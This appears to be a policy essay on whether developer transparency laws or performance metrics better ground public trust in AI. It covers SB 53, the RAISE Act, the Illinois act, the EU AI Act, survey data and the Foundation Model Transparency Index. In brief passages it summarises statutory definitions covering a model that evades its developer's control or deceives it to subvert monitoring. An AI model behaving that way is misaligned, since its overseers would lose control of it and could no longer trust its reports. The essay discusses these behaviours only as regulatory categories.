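# Transparency Requirements and Performance Metrics as Grounds for Public Trust in AI

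## Trust, transparency and performance metrics: what is being compared

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is people's willingness to rely on AI systems and the companies that build them when a failure could harm the people relying on them. Governments have started to treat this trust as something the law can help build. Several now require the companies behind the most powerful models to publish how they assess and manage risk, and California's legislature wrote into its statute that transparency can advance public trust. A rival view bases trust on results. On this view, if a system reads X-rays more accurately than radiologists do, people already have enough reason to rely on it, and an account of the company's internal procedures adds little.

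The dispute involves two easily confused questions. What makes people trust AI is a psychological question, and surveys and experiments can settle much of it. What gives people good reason to trust AI depends on the systems and the companies, not on how the public feels. A glossy brochure can raise trust without giving any reason for it, and a thorough safety inspection gives people a reason but doesn't raise trust if nobody hears about it.

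### Trust and trustworthiness

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from her Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) distinguished trust from trustworthiness. Trust is one party's willingness to rely on a person, company or system while exposed to harm if it fails. Trustworthiness is the other party's competence, honesty and reliability, which would justify trust whether or not anyone gives it. People trust con artists who do not deserve it, and nobody believed Cassandra, the prophetess of Troy, even though she told the truth. More trust is therefore not a sensible goal in itself. O'Neill wants people to place trust "with good judgement", which includes refusing it.

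Researchers who study people and machines call trust calibrated when it rises and falls with actual trustworthiness. A doctor can trust a medical AI too much by accepting every reading, including bad ones, or too little by ignoring its good readings. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, treats both as risks that calibration reduces.

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and colleagues (2021) tried to define when trust in an AI system is warranted. Trust, in their sense, requires awareness of risk. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score can trust it only if she sees that the score might be wrong and that a default would do harm. They call what a person trusts the system to do a contract, and they say it should be explicit because someone may trust a medical model on cases like those in its training data but not on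 unusual ones. A system is trustworthy relative to a contract if it can fulfill that contract, and trust is warranted when this trustworthiness causes the trust.

Warranted trust requires more than a model that works well. If a patient trusts an excellent diagnostic model because the clinic has nice furniture, the trust is correct but unwarranted, because the patient would have trusted a useless model just as much.

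Jacovi and colleagues say warranted trust can come from a reasoning process that the user can observe or from the system's outward behaviour. Neither source covers the company behind the system. O'Neill's account does, because she holds that reasonable trust requires information about both a claim and whoever is making it, and that someone must be able to check that information.

Philosophers still disagree about what trust is and how it relates to mere reliance (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*). Survey researchers use a working definition. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the largest international survey on the subject, defines trust as "a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system" based on positive expectations of how the system will operate.

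### Four things called transparency

"Transparency" is a looser word than "trust". In Jacovi and colleagues' table of the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, it covers good documentation, explanations of how a system works and the identification of AI as non-human. People also use the word for releasing a model for anyone to download. A model can meet any one of these four criteria without meeting the others. For example, a hospital that wants to buy a model to flag possible tumours in chest scans could find one that is well documented but not available for download.

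Developer transparency means that a company discloses how it builds, tests, governs and monitors its models. The vendor might publish where its training scans came from, how many tumours the model missed in trials, who in the company can halt a release and what happens when a customer reports an error. Even with all of this information, the hospital's radiologists might not know why the model flagged a particular scan, its patients might never learn that software was involved, and the model might stay on the vendor's servers.

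An AI-use label is a notice that AI produced a text, an image or a service. For the patient, one line at the foot of the results would be enough, but the patient would learn nothing from it about the vendor or its tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes several state laws, including one in Utah that requires chatbots in a variety of settings to identify themselves as synthetic.

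Interpretability, which survey studies often call "explainability", is the degree to which people can understand how a system reaches a particular output. For example, a model that reads lung scans might shade the area that counted most towards its result. A radiologist could then examine that area closely, even if the vendor had published nothing about itself.

With open access, the vendor lets anyone download the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. The hospital's engineers could then test the model on their own old scans before using it on patients. But the weights would not show which scans the vendor had trained it on, and a radiologist could not use a file of several billion numbers to understand the model's results.

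Laws that require companies to publish their risk procedures concern developer transparency. Evidence that labels or explanations raise or lower trust does not necessarily apply to these laws.

### Scores and track records

A performance metric is a number that summarises how well a system does, on a test or in actual use. For the scan model, it might be accuracy, the share of all scans it classifies correctly, or sensitivity, the share of real tumours it detects.

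The source of a performance metric matters as much as what it measures. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as ten thousand scans for which doctors already know the answer. Every vendor can take the same test, so the hospital can compare them before it buys. A record of outcomes in use counts what happened afterwards, such as tumours the model missed that were found a year later and healthy people sent for needless biopsies. This record reflects the hospital's own patients and ageing scanners, which no benchmark does. But it is slow to build, and patients bear the risk in the meantime. It also mixes the model's work with the staff's, so a radiologist who corrects the model's mistakes without reporting them makes the model's record look better.

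An accurately reported score can still leave a user unsure when to rely on a model. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that must choose between two answers and is right half the time, no better than a coin. Suppose, for illustration, that it is right 90% of the time for one half of the population and 10% of the time for the other. Its overall accuracy is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Only a user who knows about this split, and not just the overall score, can rely on the model for the people it handles well. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that "trust in model correctness" is about knowing which cases the model gets right.

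### How much the public trusts AI

Question wording strongly affects survey answers about AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent American surveys that recruited people at random. Pew and Gallup offered a middle answer, and only 9% of people in each survey chose the favourable one. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, with no middle option, and 34% chose good. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, but a single percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the question.

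Those are general attitudes. The best American sources on trust itself are Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which draws on a survey Gallup ran with Bentley University. Gillespie and colleagues cover 47 countries, but their fieldwork ended in January 2025.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers |
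|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 1,397 US adults, by telephone | How much of the time can you "trust the information generated by AI"? | Almost all 3%, most 18%, only some 49%, hardly ever 27% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | How much confidence do you have in US companies to "develop and use" AI responsibly? | A great deal or quite a bit 8%, some 25%, not too much 38%, none 21% |
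| Gallup, May 2026 | 3,270 US adults | "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" | A lot or some 27%, down from 31% in 2025 |
| Gillespie and colleagues, November 2024 to January 2025 | Over 48,000 people | "How willing are you to trust AI" (in general, or in a named use)? | Willing 46%, neither 19%, unwilling 35% |

News reports condensed the Quinnipiac result to a single figure. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) gave it as 76%. This combines the people who hardly ever trust AI's information with the much larger group who trust it some of the time. The second group may not be distrustful, since trusting a source some of the time is roughly what a well-calibrated person does when the source is sometimes wrong. YouGov (2026) asked Americans in February how much they trust AI in general, and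 58% answered not much or not at all. YouGov surveys people who sign up to its panel, a method that Roser avoids because it can badly skew results.

The questions also concern different parties. Gallup asked about businesses that use AI, most of which don't build it. The closest figure for developers comes from a later poll. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the detailed results from Pew Research Center (2026), 59% had little or no confidence in companies, the same as in August 2024, while the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67%. A disclosure law therefore requires public trust in both the companies that must comply and the government that would enforce it, and the public doubts the government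 slightly more.

Gillespie and colleagues come closest to measuring trust and trustworthiness separately, though they measure only how trustworthy people think AI is. In their data, 58% of people regard AI systems as trustworthy, but only 46% are willing to trust them. People rate AI's technical ability (65%) well above its safety and ethical soundness (52%). Willingness to trust is higher in emerging economies (57%) than in advanced ones (39%), and higher for AI in healthcare (52%) than for AI in general. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG paid for part of the study, though the university team ran it independently.

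Many people who say they distrust AI use it anyway. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51% had used AI to research something, but only 21% trusted its information most of the time or more. O'Neill noticed the same gap in 2002 among Britons who told pollsters they mistrusted institutions but kept drinking the tap water. She considers what people do better evidence of trust than what they say, provided they have an alternative. That condition matters a great deal for AI, because a patient whose hospital has already installed a model to read scans may have no way to opt out. Use is also weak evidence of trust when people risk very little, as when they ask a chatbot for a dinner recipe.

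In Quinnipiac's March poll, 76% also said that businesses are not doing enough to be open about their use of AI, which is closer to a demand for AI-use labels than for developer transparency. Quinnipiac also asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been "proven" more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the tool alone, 14% preferred a human alone, and 81% wanted both.

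### The two arguments

The case for disclosure starts from how little outsiders know. Bommasani and colleagues, writing at the request of California's governor, argued that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", and summed up their approach as "trust but verify". In Congress, Representative Don Beyer, a lead sponsor of a federal transparency bill, told Bloomberg Government that the public should have some insight into how companies train and test their models. One of the bill's supporters expects disclosure to set companies racing to build the safest models. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

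1. The information reaches the public, or people on whom the public relies, such as doctors, journalists and regulators.
2. The information is true and complete.
3. It distinguishes careful developers from careless ones.
4. People adjust their trust to it, upwards for the careful and downwards for the careless.

Whether disclosure gives people good reason to trust a company depends on whether the information is true and helps them tell companies apart. Its effect on how people feel depends on how many it reaches and how they respond. If people come to trust a company because of false disclosures, the law will have produced trust without grounds. O'Neill made a related argument that transparency destroys secrecy but does little to reduce deception, and that people who know their words will become public may write evasively.

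The case for performance appeals to how people already behave. They take medicines that they could not begin to explain, and O'Neill herself describes ordinary trust as something that people extend or withdraw as they "observe and check performance". This argument has four premises too:

1. The metric measures what matters to the people at risk.
2. Test conditions resemble the conditions of use.
3. Nothing has inflated the result, such as test questions that leaked into the model's training data.
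4. People learn of the result and respond to it.

O'Neill is just as critical of performance indicators, which she calls "at very best surrogates for the real objectives". She gives the example of schools, which have reason to pick the exam board with easier papers.

The two arguments are connected. Developers put test scores in the documents they publish, so a disclosure law can give the public performance metrics. Judging those metrics can also depend on disclosure. If the hospital cannot test the scan model itself, it must learn how the vendor ran the test to find out whether the vendor's score is inflated.

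## What the law requires AI developers to disclose

The newest American transparency laws would give the hospital in that example little help. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one for frontier models, the general-purpose systems that take the most computing power to train. None of them covers a company that makes only a tumour detector. The laws apply to a few very large developers, and most of what they require concerns catastrophes, such as AI-assisted weapons or a model that evades its developer's control.

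Judging any of these duties requires knowing who must provide the information, what it must contain, who receives it and when. The recipient matters most for public trust, because much of the information goes to a government office and never reaches the public.

### What California's law covers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It is the successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 before he convened the working group behind the California report. In its analysis, the California Legislature (2025) described SB 53 as much narrower than the vetoed bill, with a "very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency".

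*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the full statute, includes the working group's claim about transparency and public trust as a legislative finding. In the finding just before it, the legislators say more specifically that "public trust in these technologies would significantly benefit from access to information" about what frontier AI can do. Both are predictions about how people will react, and the statute includes no evidence for either. A later finding gives a plainer reason for the law, which is that the major developers already publish risk frameworks voluntarily but not all of them report consistently or fully enough.

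The duties don't quite match the finding about capabilities, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish how accurate their models are at ordinary work. The only test results the act requires are from catastrophic-risk assessments, and developers need only publish a summary of those. Someone who wants to know how often a chatbot gets drug doses wrong must rely on whatever the developer chooses to publish.

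SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York copied these definitions. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* that businesses that only use, host or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers. If a software company built a scan reader on top of a frontier model, the duties would fall on the model's developer, not the software company.

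"Catastrophic risk" is also defined narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. Harm from information already public in a similar form does not count.

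### The published framework

Every large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. the use of national standards, international standards and industry best practice;
2. the thresholds for deciding that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the way the developer assesses models against them;
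3. the safeguards it applies in response to those assessments;
4. its review of assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
5. the use of outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updates to the framework, and the point at which a changed model needs a new report;
7. the security of unreleased model weights;
8. the handling of critical safety incidents;
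9. internal governance to make sure that staff carry all this out;
10. risks from the developer's own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight.

SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover but lets each company decide how to address them. For example, one developer might withhold any model that gives a novice meaningful help with a dangerous pathogen, while another might withhold only a model that could guide the novice through the whole process. Both would meet the second requirement because both have defined a threshold. A biosecurity expert could tell which company was stricter if both had written their thresholds precisely enough to compare, but SB 53 does not require that precision.

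Still, a published framework was a voluntary promise before 2026, and the act now makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. It can still loosen a threshold, but it must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. That record of changes may be more useful than any one version of the framework for telling careful developers from careless ones.

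### The transparency report

The second public document is a transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A developer below the revenue line has to include only seven items, nearly all of which most companies would put on a product page anyway: the company's website, a way for a person to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

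Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments of the model, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. They can comply by putting the information in a system card, the longer document that usually accompanies a major model.

The word "summaries" gives developers wide discretion over how much detail to disclose. A sentence reporting that a model stayed below the company's biological-weapons threshold might satisfy the act, even though it would not show which tests the company ran, how hard the testers tried to draw out dangerous answers, or how close the model came to the threshold. The act encourages developers to disclose more than the minimum but does not require it.

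Release also determines when a developer must report, and SB 53 defines it as making a model available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly for development or evaluation does not count, and neither does the company's own use of the model. If a developer finishes a model in January, uses it to write the company's code until October, and then puts it on sale, the developer must publish its first report on that model in October.

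### What only the state sees

During those nine months, the developer would have to report to the California Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer may specify another "reasonable schedule" by writing to the office, and the act does not require the office's consent. The office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

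A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office.

The law defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over the model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so theft alone would not trigger a report under this definition. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. Deception by a model is the only category that requires no actual harm. It counts if the model deceives its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased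 catastrophic risk.

SB 53 exempts both the incident reports and the internal-use summaries from California's public-records law, so a journalist cannot obtain them by request. The state constitution required the legislature to justify this, and its reason was that the reports could contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce an anonymised, aggregated report on incidents each year for the legislature and the governor.

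Anonymous incident data is adequate for a statistical overview but does not help the public decide which developers to trust. A California resident might learn that developers reported four incidents in a year without learning whether one company had all four. The previous section's argument for disclosure depends on information that distinguishes careful developers from careless ones. Incident records are probably the best such information SB 53 generates, because they describe what happened rather than what a company planned, but the act keeps the developers' names from the public.

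Confidential reports can still give people a reason to trust AI, but only indirectly. If a competent government office reads the reports and acts on what it finds, people are safer whether or not they know about it. To rely on this oversight, though, they have to trust the office, and most Americans in Pew's survey had little confidence in the government on AI.

SB 53 also lets developers redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit, and must keep the full version for five years. The developer initially decides which redactions are necessary, and the act gives outside readers no routine access to the full version.

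### How New York and Illinois differ

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 while objecting that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine recounts. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a similar act on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the Illinois act goes significantly further than the other two by requiring yearly independent audits.

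The table draws directly on the statutes, using AGORA's copy for California, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Framework, public | Ten matters | Same ten, described "in detail" | Same ten |
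| Risk summaries for each model, public | Four summaries | Same four | Same four, in machine-readable form |
| Internal-use summaries, state only | Every three months, or a schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or a schedule the state agrees to |
| Incident reports, state only | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
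| Ownership statement to the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |

The states' incident-reporting deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. California's runs from when the developer discovers an incident, which leaves a company some room to keep investigating before it concludes that it has discovered one. In New York and Illinois, the deadline runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. All three states keep the 24-hour rule for imminent danger and exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests.

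The most important difference may be the New York office that receives disclosures. It will have the power to write rules, whereas California's has no broad power to do so, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects the Department of Financial Services to draw on almost a decade of regulating cybersecurity. Large developers must pay for the office in proportionate shares and file a statement that, for a privately held company, names everyone with a stake of 5% or more. The department will publish a list of the developers that have filed, so the public can at least see whom the law covers.

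Illinois adds the most for readers outside government. Its risk summaries must be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims", so a researcher could compare many models without copying figures out of long documents by hand. Developers must also publish the auditor's report, with redactions, and the auditor can see the unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. However, the duty to publish a framework begins only in January 2028, a year after the act takes effect.

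A developer will probably write one framework for all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the shared template as a de facto national standard, because companies release the same models across the country.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

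Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, on request. Providers must also give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. None of the three American states imposes this second duty, which would help the firm that builds a scan reader on someone else's model. Providers must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, using the AI Office's template. The summary describes sources in broad terms, such as the main datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, and does not list individual works. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation duties but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

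The act places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. They must test and secure the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Systemic risk includes large-scale harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights, so it is broader than the American definition of catastrophe.

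A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes these general duties concrete. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a safety framework and, before releasing a model, a detailed report on the model's risks. They also commit to submitting a first report on an incident within two to fifteen days, depending on its severity. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the model report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. European law is less open on this point than Californian law, which requires developers to publish the framework itself, but European regulators see more than Californian ones do.

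Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, covers the labelling of AI use, not developer transparency. Providers must ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. Those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it, as must those who publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the marking duty for generators already on the market, and in May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed on a shorter delay, to December 2026.

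### Federal proposals in the United States

No federal law yet imposes comparable duties, and the federal government has put more effort into blocking state laws than into replacing them. A presidential order directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the New York amendments. The White House's legislative framework argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The framework would let states keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety.

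Two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, have tried to trade federal duties for preemption, which means that federal law overrides state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered their first attempt in June, which a safety group criticised as too weak on the dangers of advanced AI. That draft included workforce development, AI literacy and cybersecurity as well as rules for frontier models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors turned the frontier part into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with a narrower override of state law. These changes won the support of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, according to a statement archived by Capitol Releases.

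The FRONTIER Act would require more disclosure than California does. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every frontier developer, not just large ones, would have to publish a report on a model's capabilities, risk assessments, intended uses, and restrictions. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could no longer decide alone how much its framework should contain. Theft of model weights would be reportable even if no one was hurt, unlike in California. The bill also provides for independent audits and for emergency orders that could halt a model.

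The FRONTIER Act also sets different thresholds. A developer is large if, over the preceding 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a start-up that has raised billions from investors, trains a model above 10^26 operations and earns $60 million over those three years, California requires seven basic facts about each model, while the FRONTIER Act would require a full framework. Spending is arguably a better guide than revenue to which companies can build a dangerous model, since revenue may come years after the capability.

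In exchange, states could not impose their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois acts as the targets. States could still protect minors and regulate how people use and deploy AI. Trahan defended the bill in a release archived by Capitol Releases, saying that "Americans deserve confidence" that companies develop the most powerful models responsibly.

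LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working that month on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override state AI laws. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change, though a federal standard could follow.

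Other federal proposals would cover different information. A House bill that Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced in December 2023 would have had the Federal Trade Commission set standards for what companies disclose about their training data and how they train their models. In July 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and system cards, with redactions for sensitive material. It suggested cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research and capital.

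Anthropic is an interested party. It already published a framework and system cards, so the proposal would have required little change from it while binding competitors that disclosed less. The proposal leaves a great deal to the developer's discretion, including the content of the framework, and Anthropic's interest is a reason to examine that discretion closely. That interest doesn't show that the design is bad, and SB 53 ended up with much the same structure.

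### Objections to mandatory disclosure

Companies worry first about trade secrets, since a rival could learn a lot from a detailed account of how a developer trains, tests and protects its models. SB 53 addresses this concern through summaries and redactions, and it doesn't require developers to reveal a training recipe under any of its ten matters. Companies have more grounds to object to another Californian law, AB 2013, which has no general rule allowing redactions for trade secrets. Since January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.

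Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and compels it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on, partly because xAI had described its secrets too generally to show that the law would expose any. The ruling is preliminary, but it suggests that a company will need to identify particular secrets, and the high-level summary the law requires may not contain many.

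The claim about compelled speech is harder to dismiss. American courts generally let governments require businesses to state plain facts about their products, as on a food label, but are much more sceptical of laws that make a company express an opinion on a contested subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media platforms to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A model's release date is clearly a fact, but whether the model poses a "catastrophic risk" is partly a judgement, and a developer might argue that the state is forcing it to describe its own product as a potential weapon. California's best reply is that SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds and requires them to report what they did. This makes the law easier to defend in court, but the freedom to set thresholds also makes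 developers' frameworks harder to compare.

Disclosure can also harm security. A company that published exactly how its filters catch questions about nerve agents would help people get around them. The confidential channel for incidents and internal use exists largely for this reason. But the exemption in SB 53 is broader than security requires. It permanently covers every incident report in full, including the company's name, even after the developer has fixed the flaw. An office could publish a short account of each incident once the danger had passed and withhold only the technical details, although SB 53 does not provide for this.

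Cost is the weakest objection to these laws. The legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, and the heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, several of which were already publishing similar documents. Summarising an assessment also costs far less than doing one. The objection is stronger when each state requires its own forms, deadlines and filings, and supporters of preemption rely on that argument. So far the states have mostly avoided this problem by copying one another, although a company that discovers an incident must still meet different deadlines in California and New York.

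Critics on the other side complain that the laws ignore everyday harm. Suppose a chatbot gives 60 people, in separate conversations, a wrong drug dose that puts them in hospital. More than 50 people have been seriously injured, but not in a single incident, and the chatbot did none of the three things on the statutory list, so the developer would not have to file an incident report with California. Nor would a developer have to report a hiring tool that discriminates or a companion app that worsens a teenager's depression. Yet these are the failures most people could plausibly encounter, and when Quinnipiac asked Americans about trust, it asked about the information AI gives them.

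Defenders of the narrow scope reply that other laws deal with ordinary harm. Someone injured by a product can sue, consumer-protection agencies can act against deception, and the wrong doses would eventually show up in complaints and medical records. With a catastrophe, waiting for the harm to appear would be too late, so outsiders need to see the precautions beforehand. This is a good reason to begin with catastrophic risk, but the narrow scope also limits how much trust the disclosures could justify. A reader convinced by a developer's framework has some reason to believe that the company guards against disasters, but has learned almost nothing about whether the chatbot's answers are reliable.

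## What developers disclose in practice

Before these laws took effect, AI developers largely decided for themselves how much to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 questions about their flagship foundation models, which are large general-purpose models used to build other products. The average score was about 41 out of 100. The researchers collected most of the answers in May and June 2025, before California's law was in force and more than a year before the EU could enforce its own, so the index mostly shows what companies disclose voluntarily.

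### How the index works

Each question, or indicator, has a yes-or-no answer, and a yes earns one point. Thirty-four concern the inputs to a model, such as training data and computing power. Thirty concern the model itself, including tests of what it can do and how dangerous it is, and 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company deals with misuse. Publishing terms of use, which all 13 companies did, earns the same one point as releasing a model's weights.

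Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) asked 23 companies to report on themselves. Seven agreed, or 30%, down from 74% in 2024. The researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents, using an AI agent to search for material they had missed. They left out the remaining ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. One company told them its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

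Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed on 89% of them. Each company then had a week to respond to its initial score. On average, companies clarified or corrected their answers on about 19 indicators and gained almost 10 points.

Under indicator 45, for example, a developer earns a point for publishing the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat its tests of the model's capabilities. The release must cover every capability result the developer reports, and the code must have an open-source licence. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI answered that it had released two collections of evaluation code that let anyone reproduce its results on public benchmarks. The researchers gave it zero because the code did not cover all of its tests. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM got the point after answering that all its benchmarks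 were public and that anyone could rerun them with a standard tool.

OpenAI's partial answer scored the same as no answer. IBM also had an easier task, because it reported only off-the-shelf tests. A developer that writes its own tests has more to release, and may have good reason to withhold tests that concern weapons or hacking. A single indicator is therefore a rough measure. Adding up 100 indicators averages out some of the error, but it can't remove a bias that many of them share.

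### What companies publish and what they withhold

| Company and model | 2025 score | Change from 2024 | Who wrote the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (Granite 3.3) | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer (Palmyra X5) | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs (Jamba 1.6) | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Company |
| Anthropic (Claude 4) | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google (Gemini 2.5) | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon (Nova Premier) | 39 | −2 | Company |
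| OpenAI (o3) | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek (R1) | 32 | New | Researchers |
| Meta (Llama 4) | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Alibaba (Qwen 3) | 26 | New | Researchers |
| Mistral (Medium 3) | 18 | −37 | Researchers |
| Midjourney (V7) | 14 | New | Researchers |
| xAI (Grok 3) | 14 | New | Researchers |

The index's scores fall into three groups. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs average 78, the seven companies from Anthropic down to Alibaba average 36, and the bottom three average 15. The top three all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business customer takes on some of a model's risk when it builds the model into a product, and so asks questions that ordinary users don't. The index covered five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five scored in the middle group. The researchers guess that big developers want to avoid an embarrassing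 score but gain little from a very good one.

These are hints at best, because they come from only 13 companies. IBM may also have had less to protect. It put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at about $10 million, while the developers of the models that probably took the most computing power to train disclosed the least about that computing power.

Companies were most open about the rules they set for other people. They earned 69% of the points on acceptable-use policies and 75% on safeguards for people building on the model. They earned 15% on the properties of their training data, 26% on computing power, 25% on how much people use the model and for what, and 29% on its impact, such as which products and customers rely on it. No company published detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. This gap also matters for trust based on performance, because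 a track record requires counts of both failures and uses, and outsiders mostly lack both.

Twelve of the 13 companies published results on capabilities, which help to sell the product. But readers had little with which to judge these results. Only AI21 Labs and IBM let outsiders reproduce theirs, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Such overlap can inflate scores. Even IBM had not measured it for Granite 3, though it promised a figure for its next model.

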